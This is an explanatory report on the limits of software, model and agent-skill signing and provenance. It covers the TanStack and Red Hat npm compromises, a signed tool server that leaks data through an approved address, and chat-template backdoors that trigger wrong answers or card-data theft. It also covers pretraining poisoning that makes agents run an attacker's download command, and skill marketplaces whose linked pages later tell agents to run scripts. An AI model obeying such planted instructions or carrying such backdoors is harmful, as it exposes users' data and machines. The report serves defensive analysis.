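Level 3 does not cover the mistake that let the attacker in. A workflow that runs strangers' code with too many privileges can leak other credentials, even if it can't affect the release. The SLSA specification also limits Level 3 to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". If a maintainer approves a malicious change, a Level 3 service will still build it. The level applies to a single package, not to its dependencies.

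The attack on Red Hat three weeks later shows that malicious packages can have valid provenance. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), malware in an extension for the code editor VS Code compromised a GitHub account on 29 May. The intruder used the account to change code in Red Hat's repositories, and on 1 June published malicious versions of 32 packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* counts 96 malicious versions, all with valid provenance. Three of the packages were MCP tool servers.

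The intruder created temporary branches, replaced the release workflow on them with his own, and let it publish. npm's trusted publishing checked the repository and the workflow's file name but not the branch, so it accepted the upload. According to SafeDep, npm's signature-checking command reported the malicious versions as verified. For a time the newest version of every affected package was malicious, so users who updated to escape the attack installed malicious code again. Red Hat has since removed the malicious versions and found no customer product that contained them.

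An intruder who could change the source and start a build could probably also have obtained valid Level 3 provenance, by having an approved shared workflow build the malicious code. Checking the branch would have been more useful, since clean versions came from the main branch and the malicious ones from branches with odd names. Checking for evidence of code review, which the Source Track in SLSA version 1.2 lets a project record, would also have been more useful. According to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*, the security company Wiz found that the malicious commits had bypassed review.

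| Check before installing | TanStack's malicious packages | Red Hat's malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature and provenance | Pass | Pass |
| Expected repository and workflow | Pass | Pass |
| Expected branch | Pass | Fail |
| Proof that somebody reviewed the source code | Probably pass, because the attack was not in the reviewed code | Fail |
| Level 3 build | Fail | Probably pass, if the attacker used an approved workflow |

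No single check in the table would have caught both attacks. The branch check can also add many alerts. Santos-Grueiro found that a rule accepting only previously seen identities caused far fewer alerts when it ignored the branch or tag, but that version would have accepted Red Hat's malicious packages.

One more check, on whether the builds succeeded, would have exposed TanStack's packages. Both builds had failed, and a failed build should not publish anything. The SLSA project says an alert on such uploads would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard provenance tools do not check a build's outcome. An attacker who knew about the alert would avoid it by making sure the tests passed.

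A contributor to xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, gained the maintainers' trust over a long period, became able to make releases himself, and hid a backdoor in them, which was discovered in 2024. He didn't need to steal anybody's identity, because his signatures were genuine and every check on his own identity would have passed. The SLSA specification says that it does not address publishers who intentionally produce malicious software. A dishonest publisher can also replace an honest one. An early draft of the standard lists, among the threats SLSA could not yet counter, a popular extension whose author sells it to somebody who secretly adds code to mine cryptocurrency. If Mira sold city-weather along with its signing key, Tom would see no change.

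### A signed tool that leaks data

If a signed component may be malicious, Tom can still limit what it can do, usually by running it in a restricted environment that allows only certain files and internet addresses. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that these restrictions are not enough to stop a tool from leaking data through an address it is supposed to use.

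Their main example is a tool server that reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside OCR (text recognition) service. The tool does this job correctly, but it also contains hidden code:

1. The agent asks the tool to process a confidential salary sheet. The hidden code keeps a copy in memory.
2. Later the agent asks it to process an invoice, which the OCR service is allowed to see.
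3. The hidden code adds the salary sheet to the request. The signature is valid and the address is on the approved list, so the request goes through.

The researchers tried this attack three times in each of the seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts the files and addresses a tool server can use. The tool leaked data every time. With its strongest controls on, MCPGuard did block a separate attempt to send data to an unapproved address. It is designed to control where a program sends data, but not which data the program sends there.

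Aun and colleagues propose a different method called germline execution. The tool starts once as a clean process that never receives user data. For each request, the system makes a temporary copy of that process, gives the copy only the data its destination is allowed to receive, and deletes the copy afterwards. If a request involves two destinations with different permissions, the system makes two copies. The hidden code still runs, but the copy that connects to the OCR service never receives the salary sheet.

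The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the requests a destination d receives are a function of five inputs:

requests to d = F(public details of the call, items d may see, saved data d may see, a fixed clock and random seed, replies the copy may receive)

F can be any program, including one written by an attacker. When d is the OCR service, the salary sheet isn't among the inputs, so F can't reveal it there.

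To test the method, the team wrote 52 signed releases with hidden code for five tool servers, which handled documents, databases, web pages, code checking and email. They put random marker strings in the protected files and counted a leak whenever a marker reached a destination that should not have received it. There were 51 attack cases, and they ran each three times under six kinds of protection:

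| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, plus confidentiality labels on the tool's replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, plus limits on files and addresses | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, plus a new process for each request | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with one copy holding all the data | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

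The 5.9 per cent figure is for a deliberately weakened version of the researchers' own method, so the ordinary defences leaked data in 9.8 to 74.5 per cent of runs. In six of the 114 runs in the first row, the agent, not the tool, passed on the data.

It is safer to treat the 153 runs as 51 cases. Every count in the table is a multiple of three, as are the counts for each type of attack, so repeating a case seems to have almost always given the same result. The same people wrote the attacks and the defence, so the percentages show which kinds of attack each defence misses but can't predict how often real tool servers would leak. The team also used a language model to generate 91 more malicious variants. Limits on addresses stopped the 71 that contacted an attacker's server but none of the 20 that used an approved one. Germline execution leaked nothing in any of the 91.

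The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **Isolation works.** The copies can't pass data to one another, and the clean process holds no user data. The proof does not cover information that leaks through the timing of requests.
- **The surrounding software is correct.** This includes the operating system's kernel, the program that forwards requests, and the code that checks signatures.
- **The labels are right.** Somebody has to mark which data is confidential and which destinations may see it.
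- **Call details are public.** The method does not protect the function's name, its arguments, or the names of files. Confidential text has to travel as a labelled item.
- **Replies are labelled cautiously.** The system treats a reply from an outside service as containing anything that service was ever allowed to see.

The labels are probably the biggest obstacle for someone like Tom. A company may already classify its documents, but few people label the files on their own laptops, and an agent could easily put a confidential sentence into a function's arguments. The method also covers only data leaks, so a malicious tool could still send a harmful command to a service it is allowed to use. Remote tool servers are harder to handle too, because the system can't copy a process on somebody else's machine and has to rely on cautious labels, which block some harmless requests.

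The method is otherwise reasonably practical. Four official tool servers ran without changes and gave the same results in 780 calls, apart from the time reported by a clock function. The median time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice next to the seconds a language model takes to respond.

### What signatures do stop

The TanStack attacker had to combine three weaknesses to publish under the project's name. Without signatures and trusted publishing, a stolen password would often have been enough. Signatures also stop anybody who handles a file after signing from changing it without being detected. The SLSA specification mentions a researcher who ran mirrors for several popular registries and could have used them to distribute malicious packages. Users who checked provenance would have noticed.

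Provenance also helps against impostors. In a dependency confusion attack, someone uploads a package under a name that a company uses for internal software, hoping that the company's computers will fetch the wrong one. The attacker can sign the fake package but can't produce provenance from the company's repository. According to the SLSA project, Level 2 is enough to stop this attack if the installer knows which repository to expect.

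Signed records also make attacks easier to investigate. SafeDep compared the provenance of a clean Red Hat package with that of the malicious version that followed it. The repository and workflow were the same, but the branch was different. That difference led the researchers to the commit that had replaced the workflow, without access to Red Hat's internal logs. The commits themselves were much less reliable evidence. They carried the name of a real Red Hat engineer, but they were unsigned, so anyone could have written that name. Provenance couldn't show how the intruder had gained access, which Red Hat established later.

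A long-lived certificate also gives a publisher something to revoke. OpenAI planned to revoke its old macOS certificate on 12 June 2026, a month after the attack. Revoking it immediately might have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. In the meantime, OpenAI arranged to block new notarisations (the Apple approvals that macOS expects by default) so that malware signed with the old certificate would not open normally.

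TanStack had no such certificate to revoke, because keyless signing uses a new key each time. Blocking TanStack's identity would have blocked its legitimate releases as well. The project published a list of the 84 bad versions and advised users to pin their packages to versions from before the attack. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack also cleared its caches, removed the unsafe workflow pattern and tightened its controls on publishing. An installer that accepted only the digests of versions it already had would have rejected the malicious ones, but it would also have rejected security fixes until somebody approved them.

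## What does a signature on a model cover?

A model needs more than its weights to run, and a signature protects only the files that the signer included. Even a signature over every file doesn't show what the model learned in training, when an attacker may have planted behaviour without the publisher's knowledge. The signature also doesn't carry over to smaller or specialised copies of the model, which are mostly what people run on their own computers.

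### The parts of a published model

A model usually arrives as a folder with several kinds of file:

| Part | What it does | Can it run code on the user's machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Only in unsafe formats such as pickle |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights that adjust an existing model | Same as weights |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered pieces the model reads | Not normally |
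| Configuration | Gives the model's dimensions and settings | Not by itself, but it can point to loading code |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation into the form the model expects | Yes, though a sandbox should confine it |
| Loading code | Runs models with unusual designs | Yes |

All six can change how the model behaves. An altered tokenizer, for example, could swap the numbers for "allow" and "deny".

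Pickle files contain instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and these instructions can call any Python function while the file loads, including one that runs a shell command (tianpan.co, *Sign Your Weights*, 2026). Hugging Face made the safer safetensors format its default in 2023, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found it in only 6.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face that included weights. That figure counts models rather than downloads, so it doesn't show how often people load unsafe files.

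### A backdoor in the chat template

A safe weight format does not protect the chat template, a small program that runs every time the model receives a message. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor there without touching the weights. The attack used GGUF, which packs a whole model, including its template, into one file. The change took fewer than ten lines. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted hidden instructions above everything else the model read.

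The researchers tested 18 models with 500 questions under each of four conditions, using a clean or altered template with or without the phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instructions told the model to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent when the altered template was used with the phrase, and hardly changed in the other conditions. In a second test, an agent shopping on a mock website sent the customer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and in none of the three others. The purchase went through normally each time.

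Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a downloaded template with the original developer's, which would expose the added lines. But companies often customise templates for good reasons, so the comparison would also raise many false alarms.

If a template is a separate file, the signature covers it only if the publisher includes it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, and treating templates and configuration as editable. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have stopped that paper's attack, but open registries rarely require this.

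### One signature over a list of files

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing a whole release at once. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. The signing program computes a digest for every file, lists the digests with the file paths in a manifest, and signs the manifest:

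manifest = [(path 1, Hash(file 1)), (path 2, Hash(file 2)), ...]
signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

It stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, often called model.sig. This detached signature leaves the model's files unchanged, so existing software can still load them.

The signer can choose among three ways of proving who they are:

- **A Sigstore identity**, which ties the signature to an account login.
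- **A certificate**, from a commercial authority, from the company's own, or signed by the publisher itself. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.
- **A plain key**, which the user has to get from the publisher by some other route.

Suppose Mira publishes a small model that turns forecasts into friendly sentences. It has three files, and she signs them together. Somebody who runs a mirror then edits the chat template. Tom's software first checks Mira's signature on the manifest, which is valid because the manifest hasn't changed. It then computes the digests again (shortened and invented here):

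| File | Digest in Mira's manifest | Digest of Tom's copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 9c41… | 9c41… | Match |
| tokenizer.json | 27be… | 27be… | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | e05a… | 71d3… | Mismatch |

One mismatch is enough to reject the model. If the attacker also writes 71d3… into the manifest, Mira's signature no longer verifies. If the attacker signs the new manifest himself, the check still fails as long as Tom has told his software to expect Mira. The tool can't choose the expected signer for Tom. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main OMS tool, there are no sensible defaults for verification.

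The attacker's easiest option is to delete model.sig. That works if Tom's software treats a model with a missing signature as an ordinary unsigned model. To stop this attack, the software has to refuse the model, which is practical only if Tom never uses unsigned models or keeps a list of publishers who always sign.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These include models from other companies. For example, the catalogue marks a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 as signed, but the signature shows only that NVIDIA published those files, not that they match Meta's release. NVIDIA also instructs users to download the certificate from its catalogue service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together,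 and only users who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

IBM signs its Granite models, which it distributes through Hugging Face. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, models up to version 4.2 use a Sigstore identity, and those from 5.0 use a certificate that leads back to the commercial authority DigiCert. DigiCert serves many other companies, so users also have to compare the fingerprints that the verification tool prints with those on IBM's page to confirm that the certificate is IBM's. IBM still calls model signing experimental.

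Google and Kaggle, its registry for models and datasets, have worked on a prototype that signs models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the registry would confirm the uploader's identity to Sigstore, sign the model during the upload, and show on its website whether the signature is valid. Like npm's signing, this would spare publishers the work, but it would also sign anything uploaded by a thief with Mira's password, in this case under her name. Because it would act as an identity provider, the registry could also sign as any of its users.

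The largest gap is on Hugging Face. Schorlemmer and colleagues found a signing rate of 0.1 per cent there in 2023, before OMS existed, and Fogel and colleagues reported in 2026 that people still redistribute GGUF files without signatures.

Few systems check signatures automatically. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, compares checksums by itself, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate step. The user has to find the model's profile and version, download the model, signature and certificate, and then run the verification tool. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that enforcing OMS signatures on downloaded models is still generally manual. An add-on distributed by Red Hat can check a model before a server starts, but operators have to mark each server that should use it.

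Kliukovkin has proposed building the signature check into KServe, a widely used platform for running models on company servers. KServe would not start a model if the signature was missing or wrong, or if the checking program crashed. The proposal also requires the signed model's name, and its version where available, to match what the operator expects. This helps against rollback attacks, which OMS alone doesn't prevent, but it doesn't fully prevent them either.

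Hashing a large file can add little time if it is done during the download. In Kliukovkin's test, a 140-gigabyte download took 37 minutes, and computing the digest as the data arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to that time. Reading the whole file again afterwards added 53 per cent. The test machine's disk was fairly slow, so hashing could become the bottleneck on faster equipment. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow for checks at every stage of a model's life, and proposes hashing on graphics processors instead.

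### A backdoor that every signature check would pass

Google (2025) identifies several points where someone could tamper with a model and says that signing could prevent most of those attacks. But an attacker who influences the training data changes the model before there is anything to sign, because training fits the weights to whatever is in the data. A digest of those weights does not show whether they are harmless.

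Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether an attacker who can only add documents to the training data could make an agent run a harmful command. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, of which 0.1 per cent, or roughly half a million documents, was poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing. One, a note about a software fix, mentioned that a certain folder now required a command that downloads and runs a script from a web address the attacker controls.

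The researchers then turned the models into command-line agents with three further stages of training on clean data. They tested two triggers, each with about 1,000 new prompts. One was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on that company's machines. The other was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. For each prompt they ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if it produced the harmful command at least once:

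| Model size | Path containing "anthropic" | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. Models trained on clean data never produced it, even with the trigger. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean model, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

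If Mira had trained that model and signed it with OMS, every digest would match and the certificate would correctly name her. Safetensors wouldn't help either, because the harmful command is text that the model generates and the agent then runs.

The 92.7 per cent figure overstates the risk of any single request, since it allows 32 attempts. The models were also much smaller than leading commercial ones, though the attack became stronger with size in every configuration tested. Half a million documents would be a lot for an attacker to place. With only 2,500, the largest model still responded to the rare string on 1.4 per cent of prompts, though in a single training run. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simpler backdoor, which makes a model's output useless, in models of up to 13 billion weights.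 The number of documents an attacker needs therefore probably depends a good deal on how complicated the planted behaviour is.

### After fine-tuning, merging or quantising

People often change a model after its publisher has signed it. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, merging combines the weights of several models, and quantising stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. All three produce new weight files with new digests, so the original signature no longer matches. If the user keeps an adapter separate, however, the original files stay the same and only the adapter needs its own signature.

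Suppose a volunteer named Ivo quantises Mira's model and Tom downloads the result. Ivo can sign his copy, but his signature shows only that he published it. Tom also needs an attestation that Ivo's file came from Mira's, and some way to test that claim.

In principle, anyone could repeat a quantisation and compare digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained a usable file. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly and explain any mismatch. In 148 cases the original weights were available, and so was the calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding), unless the file had apparently used none. The missing information was how the publisher had built the quantising program, and GGUF has no field for it.

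The files were not impossible to rebuild. Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four repositories with unusually complete descriptions. One matched using the published information alone. Seven matched on an ordinary Intel-type processor after the researchers supplied two missing details:

- **The precision of each block of weights.** A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a single recipe, but publishers often store some blocks more precisely than the standard recipe does.
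- **How the program rounds.** Some builds combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, while others round twice. The tiny differences change which values the program stores.

One compiler setting made the rounding consistent across the tested machines with no measurable loss of quality, but it is not the default. An attempt to recreate one publisher's calibration data from the text linked on its page also failed, so publishers need to supply the exact file.

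An attacker could hide edits in the tiny differences between Ivo's file and a rebuilt copy, so only an exact match rules them out. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small random edits could pass as ordinary rounding differences. They also made a targeted change that caused the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" and was small enough to escape all their statistical tests.

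One proposal is for the person who quantises a model to sign a manifest of everything used to produce the quantised file: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the build details and the remaining files. Volunteers would rebuild the file and publish signed results in a transparency log, so that a user could check those results without rebuilding it.

A rebuild would not reveal that someone had prepared the original model to misbehave only after quantising. Ivo could follow every step honestly, and the volunteers would still reproduce the same harmful file. Fine-tuning is also much harder to repeat than quantising, because the volunteers would need the training data and a lot of computing time.

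### Recording lineage and training data

A model's lineage is the record of which models and data it came from. Hugging Face lets publishers state this in a model's description. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models there, of which 29.6 per cent listed a base model and 7.1 per cent listed any training datasets. Uploaders write these statements themselves, and nothing stops them from listing someone else's model as the base of an unrelated one.

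Several kinds of signed record could make such statements easier to check. ralphbean, in a GitHub discussion, points out that they could all share the same format:

| Record | Contents | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | Digests of the model's files | The signer vouched for exactly these files |
| SLSA provenance | The process that built the model | Which process the build service recorded |
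| Bill of materials | Datasets, base models and software | What the signer says went into the model |

The discussion leaves open whether the OMS signature should also cover the digests of the other records. If it doesn't cover them, somebody could remove a bill of materials without invalidating the model's signature. Maruseac and colleagues want to add training data sources, hardware and similar details to OMS itself, in cooperation with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The coalition's guide, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), also aims at tamper-proof records about models.

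Sharif's more ambitious proposal, a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, links signed statements from the training data through to each answer the model gives. Liu and Tsai examined one lifecycle draft of this kind and found that it recorded the digests of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantising tool, but did not require the calibration data, which someone would need to repeat the quantisation.

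A signed list of datasets stops the publisher from quietly changing it later, but the publisher could have left something out. Trusted hardware, a processor that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, could reduce that risk because the record wouldn't depend only on the publisher's honesty. Kliukovkin mentions a research system, Atlas, that combines such hardware with transparency logs. Even a complete and truthful record would not show that the data was clean, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned collection would also have had a valid digest.

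Lineage records would be most useful after somebody discovered the poisoned documents. Investigators could look up which models had trained on that collection and which fine-tuned, merged or quantised copies descended from them, then warn the people using them. Hugging Face's current descriptions would not support that search, since they name no dataset for 93 per cent of the models.

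## What does a signature on an agent skill cover?

A signature on a skill covers the files in its folder at the time the publisher signed it. It doesn't cover later versions, the web pages and packages that the skill tells the agent to fetch, or how a language model interprets the instructions. Some marketplaces also link to code on other sites, where a different person may later control the same address. NVIDIA signs every skill in its public catalogue with OMS, the format for signing models.

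### Every file in the folder

An agent may read or run any file in a skill's folder. If Mira signed only SKILL.md, somebody could rewrite forecast.py or a reference document without invalidating her signature. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign in which the main files contained ordinary instructions and the harmful command was in a separate setup guide, which agents opened only when they had to install the program.

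Signing files one at a time doesn't solve this. In November 2026 the security firm AIR reported fake "improved" copies of popular coding skills that attacked Windows computers. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), each copy included a genuine, validly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++. The attacker had renamed the updater and placed a harmful library beside it, which the updater loaded when it started, so checking the updater's signature would not have revealed the attack. A signature over the whole folder ties every file to one publisher, and the makers of Notepad++ had not signed any such folder.

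### How NVIDIA signs its skills

NVIDIA's catalogue is a GitHub repository with 110 skills for its own products. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that each skill's folder contains a detached signature, skill.oms.sig, which covers all the other files and subfolders. To check it, a user needs the folder, the signature file and the trust root, which is NVIDIA's root certificate. The checking tool confirms that the signer's certificate leads back to that root, then recomputes the files' digests and compares them with the signed list.

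The tool can also reject files that are not on the list. Suppose Mira signed city-weather this way, and forecast.py uses a common Python library to contact the weather service. Python searches a script's own folder first when it looks for libraries. If another program on Tom's computer put a file with the library's name next to forecast.py, Python would load that file instead. Every file on Mira's list would still match, so only a strict check, which fails if there are extra files, would detect the added file.

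NVIDIA recommends strict checking for production releases, but the commands in its repository and in its announcement of the scheme both include an option to ignore unsigned files. A user who copies either command loses the protection of strict checking. The option may be there because running Python code often leaves cache files in the folder, which would make a strict check fail.

NVIDIA says that signing "does not prove a skill is safe". It advises publishers to scan and review a skill before signing it, but the signature covers more than the required scan. NVIDIA's *Release Checklist* lists folders that the scan skips, including those for test data, old versions and installed JavaScript packages. If a published skill contains one of these folders, the signature shows that the folder's contents haven't changed since NVIDIA signed them, but not that the scanner examined them.

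Most users probably never check the signature. In the repository's quick-start instructions, users install skills with a command-line tool from the web-hosting company Vercel and start using them immediately. A separate section further down the page covers verification, which requires installing another program. NVIDIA says that it is "publicly experimenting" with signing.

Some installers would also break the signature. GitHub's gh skill command (GitHub, 2026) records where a skill came from by writing the repository, version and a digest into SKILL.md. This helps users trace a copy they have moved between projects, but it changes a file the publisher signed, so an OMS check on the installed copy would fail even though nobody has tampered with it. Tom could verify the folder before installing it, but he would then have no simple way to check the copy his agent uses.

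### Where users get the root certificate

An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* named the root certificate file but didn't give a download location. The current version instructs users to download it from the same GitHub repository as the skills.

NVIDIA's model catalogue has the same weakness. An intruder who could replace both the certificate and the signed files would deceive anyone who hadn't already saved the genuine certificate.

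For a new user, then, the signature adds almost nothing to the security of the repository. It is more useful for copies obtained elsewhere, since NVIDIA also distributes its skills through other catalogues and plans to add more. If one of those catalogues altered a skill, a user with the right certificate would notice.

NVIDIA could fix this by distributing the certificate through a channel that someone who broke into the repository couldn't change. An agent's developer could build the certificate into the agent, as Cosign does with Sigstore's starting keys. NVIDIA could also publish the certificate's fingerprint on a website, as IBM does for its models, but NVIDIA's documentation site would be a poor choice because its source text is in the same repository.

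### Pages the agent fetches later

In June 2026 AIR tested what happens when a skill depends on a page outside its folder. Its skill, brand-landingpage, claimed to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The Hacker News (2026) describes the test:

1. AIR wrote a skill with no setup instructions of its own. It sent the agent to a web address that resembled Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to Google's real documentation.
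2. AIR offered the skill to a collection on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars, which users award to projects they like. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then benefited from the collection's star count.
3. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

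Every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe. Step 4 did not change the folder, so a signature on it would have verified before and after.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Constantin (2026) notes in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that this figure is AIR's own. Nobody has independently confirmed it, and AIR had a commercial reason to make existing skill marketplaces look unsafe because it was about to launch one. The method would work whatever the true number, and Unit 42 reported that criminals had already used it on ClawHub.

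Many legitimate skills have a similar weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues flagged up to 17.7 per cent of ClawHub's skills for exposure to third-party content, compared with the 2.9 per cent of skills that depended on outside instructions. A skill that summarises web pages, for example, has to read text by strangers, who may have included instructions for the agent.

### Packages, updates and the model's reading

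A skill may tell the agent to install packages from npm or PyPI. If it names a package without a version, the agent will usually get whatever the package's owner published most recently. Sometimes nobody owns the package name yet. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports a case in which skills contained commands for npm packages that a language model had invented, and attackers later registered those names. If somebody had signed one of these skills before an attacker registered the name, the signature would still have been valid afterward.

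A publisher can extend the signature to cover a package by writing the package's digest into the skill. Any change to the package can then be detected, as long as the agent's installer checks the package against the signed digest. The same approach works for a web page that doesn't change.

Each update needs a new signature. As with models, Tom's software will flag an unsigned update only if it has a record that Mira signs her releases, and the signature alone doesn't prevent a rollback to an older version.

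Two agents may act differently on identical copies of a skill, because SKILL.md is ordinary text that a language model has to interpret. If Mira writes "delete old forecasts when you finish", one model might remove only the forecast files, while another might empty the folder that contains them. Tom's agent could also start behaving differently after its developer switches to a new model, even though the skill and its signature haven't changed.

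The Agent Skills specification has an experimental field, allowed-tools, which lists tools the agent may use without asking the user. According to the specification, support for this field may vary between agents. A signature protects the field from changes but doesn't control how an agent applies it.

### Skills that a stranger could take over

ClawHub hosts its skills on its own servers. skills.sh, a larger marketplace run by Vercel, is mostly an index that sends users to GitHub for the files. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that sending users to GitHub allows a stranger to take over some skills without stealing anyone's password.

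When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. Someone else can then register the old username and create a repository with the same name, which ends the redirect. The marketplace's unchanged link now leads to that person's files. GitHub prevents this for repositories whose downloads have passed a certain threshold, so less popular ones are most at risk.

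The researchers collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. To find vulnerable ones, they registered the abandoned usernames and entered the old repository names to see whether GitHub would allow them. They stopped before creating the repositories, so the redirects kept working. They have kept the usernames to stop attackers from taking them.

| Marketplace | Vulnerable repositories | Skills affected | Most stars on one of these repositories |
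|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | 5 | 77 | 48 |
| SkillsDirectory | 2 | 44 | 159 |

The 121 affected skills are a small share of those collected, and most had few users. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The true total is probably higher because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. Links to GitHub also go out of date often, and the marketplaces listed 21,800 skills that were no longer in the linked repositories.

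A signature would help people who already had the skill if their software remembered the original publisher's key, but it would do little for new users. Software that identified publishers only by GitHub username would also accept the stranger who now has that name. It would have to record something that doesn't pass to the username's next owner, such as the account's internal number.

### Clones that changed after people installed them

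In a campaign that Zenity Labs described, an attacker copied the repository of an AI tool called Paperclip into a GitHub organisation with a similar name on 2 July 2026. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still identical to the originals. On 11 July, after the skills had been installed thousands of times, the attacker added a harmful setup guide in seven places. Agents that followed it downloaded a program that collected passwords and access keys.

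Zenity reported the skills, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours. By then, on 2 August, the installation counters for the whole family had passed 1.7 million. skills.sh counts installations rather than people, and one person could install several of the skills, some of which referred to one another. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected. Zenity (2026) announced the findings together with its own free tool for testing skills, so it also had a service to promote.

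The same attacker uploaded harmful packages to PyPI twice. Researchers found the first upload in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the altered skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. Several security companies watch PyPI closely, but skill marketplaces probably don't get the same attention yet.

The attacker could have signed both the clean and the harmful versions with one key, so software that checked only whether the signer had changed would have found nothing unusual. The signer's name might have exposed the fraud at the start, but only to a user who knew the real publisher of Paperclip's skills. GitHub's command has an option that, according to Arch Linux's *gh skill install*, can detect a republished skill and install the original instead. This may help with some copies, but if the option relies on the origin that gh skill writes into SKILL.md, an attacker could evade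 detection by deleting that line.

Removing the first copy doesn't always end an attack. AIR's November campaign continued after the original account was gone, and ThreatRoundup reports that 487 public repositories still contained the harmful files on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, which are users' copies of a GitHub repository, and 20 belonged to real developers whose access token the attacker had stolen.

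### Comparing the remedies

Each of the common remedies stops some of these attacks and has no effect on others:

| Remedy | Linked page changes (AIR's test) | Stranger takes over an old address | Clone turns harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the skill's digest | No effect | Protects existing users | Protects existing users |
| Wait before accepting updates | No effect | Helps if somebody reports the change in time | Helps if somebody reports the change in time |
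| Host copies on the marketplace | No effect | Protects users, who no longer depend on the link | No effect if the clone's owner can upload new versions |
| Put outside content in the folder | Prevents the change, if the marketplace insists on it | No effect | Forces the attacker to include the harmful program |
| Sign each release | No effect | Protects users whose software knows the original key | No effect, because the attacker can sign the clone |

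**Pinning** is the easiest to adopt because the publisher doesn't have to do anything. GitHub's `gh skill` can pin a skill to a tag or a commit. A commit's identifier depends on its content, so nobody can change the files without changing the identifier. The repository's owner can normally move a tag to a different commit. Owners can make a release immutable, so that even administrators can't alter it, but they have to turn this setting on. Unless the user asks for a particular version, `gh skill install` takes the latest tagged release or, if there isn't one, the newest files in the repository.

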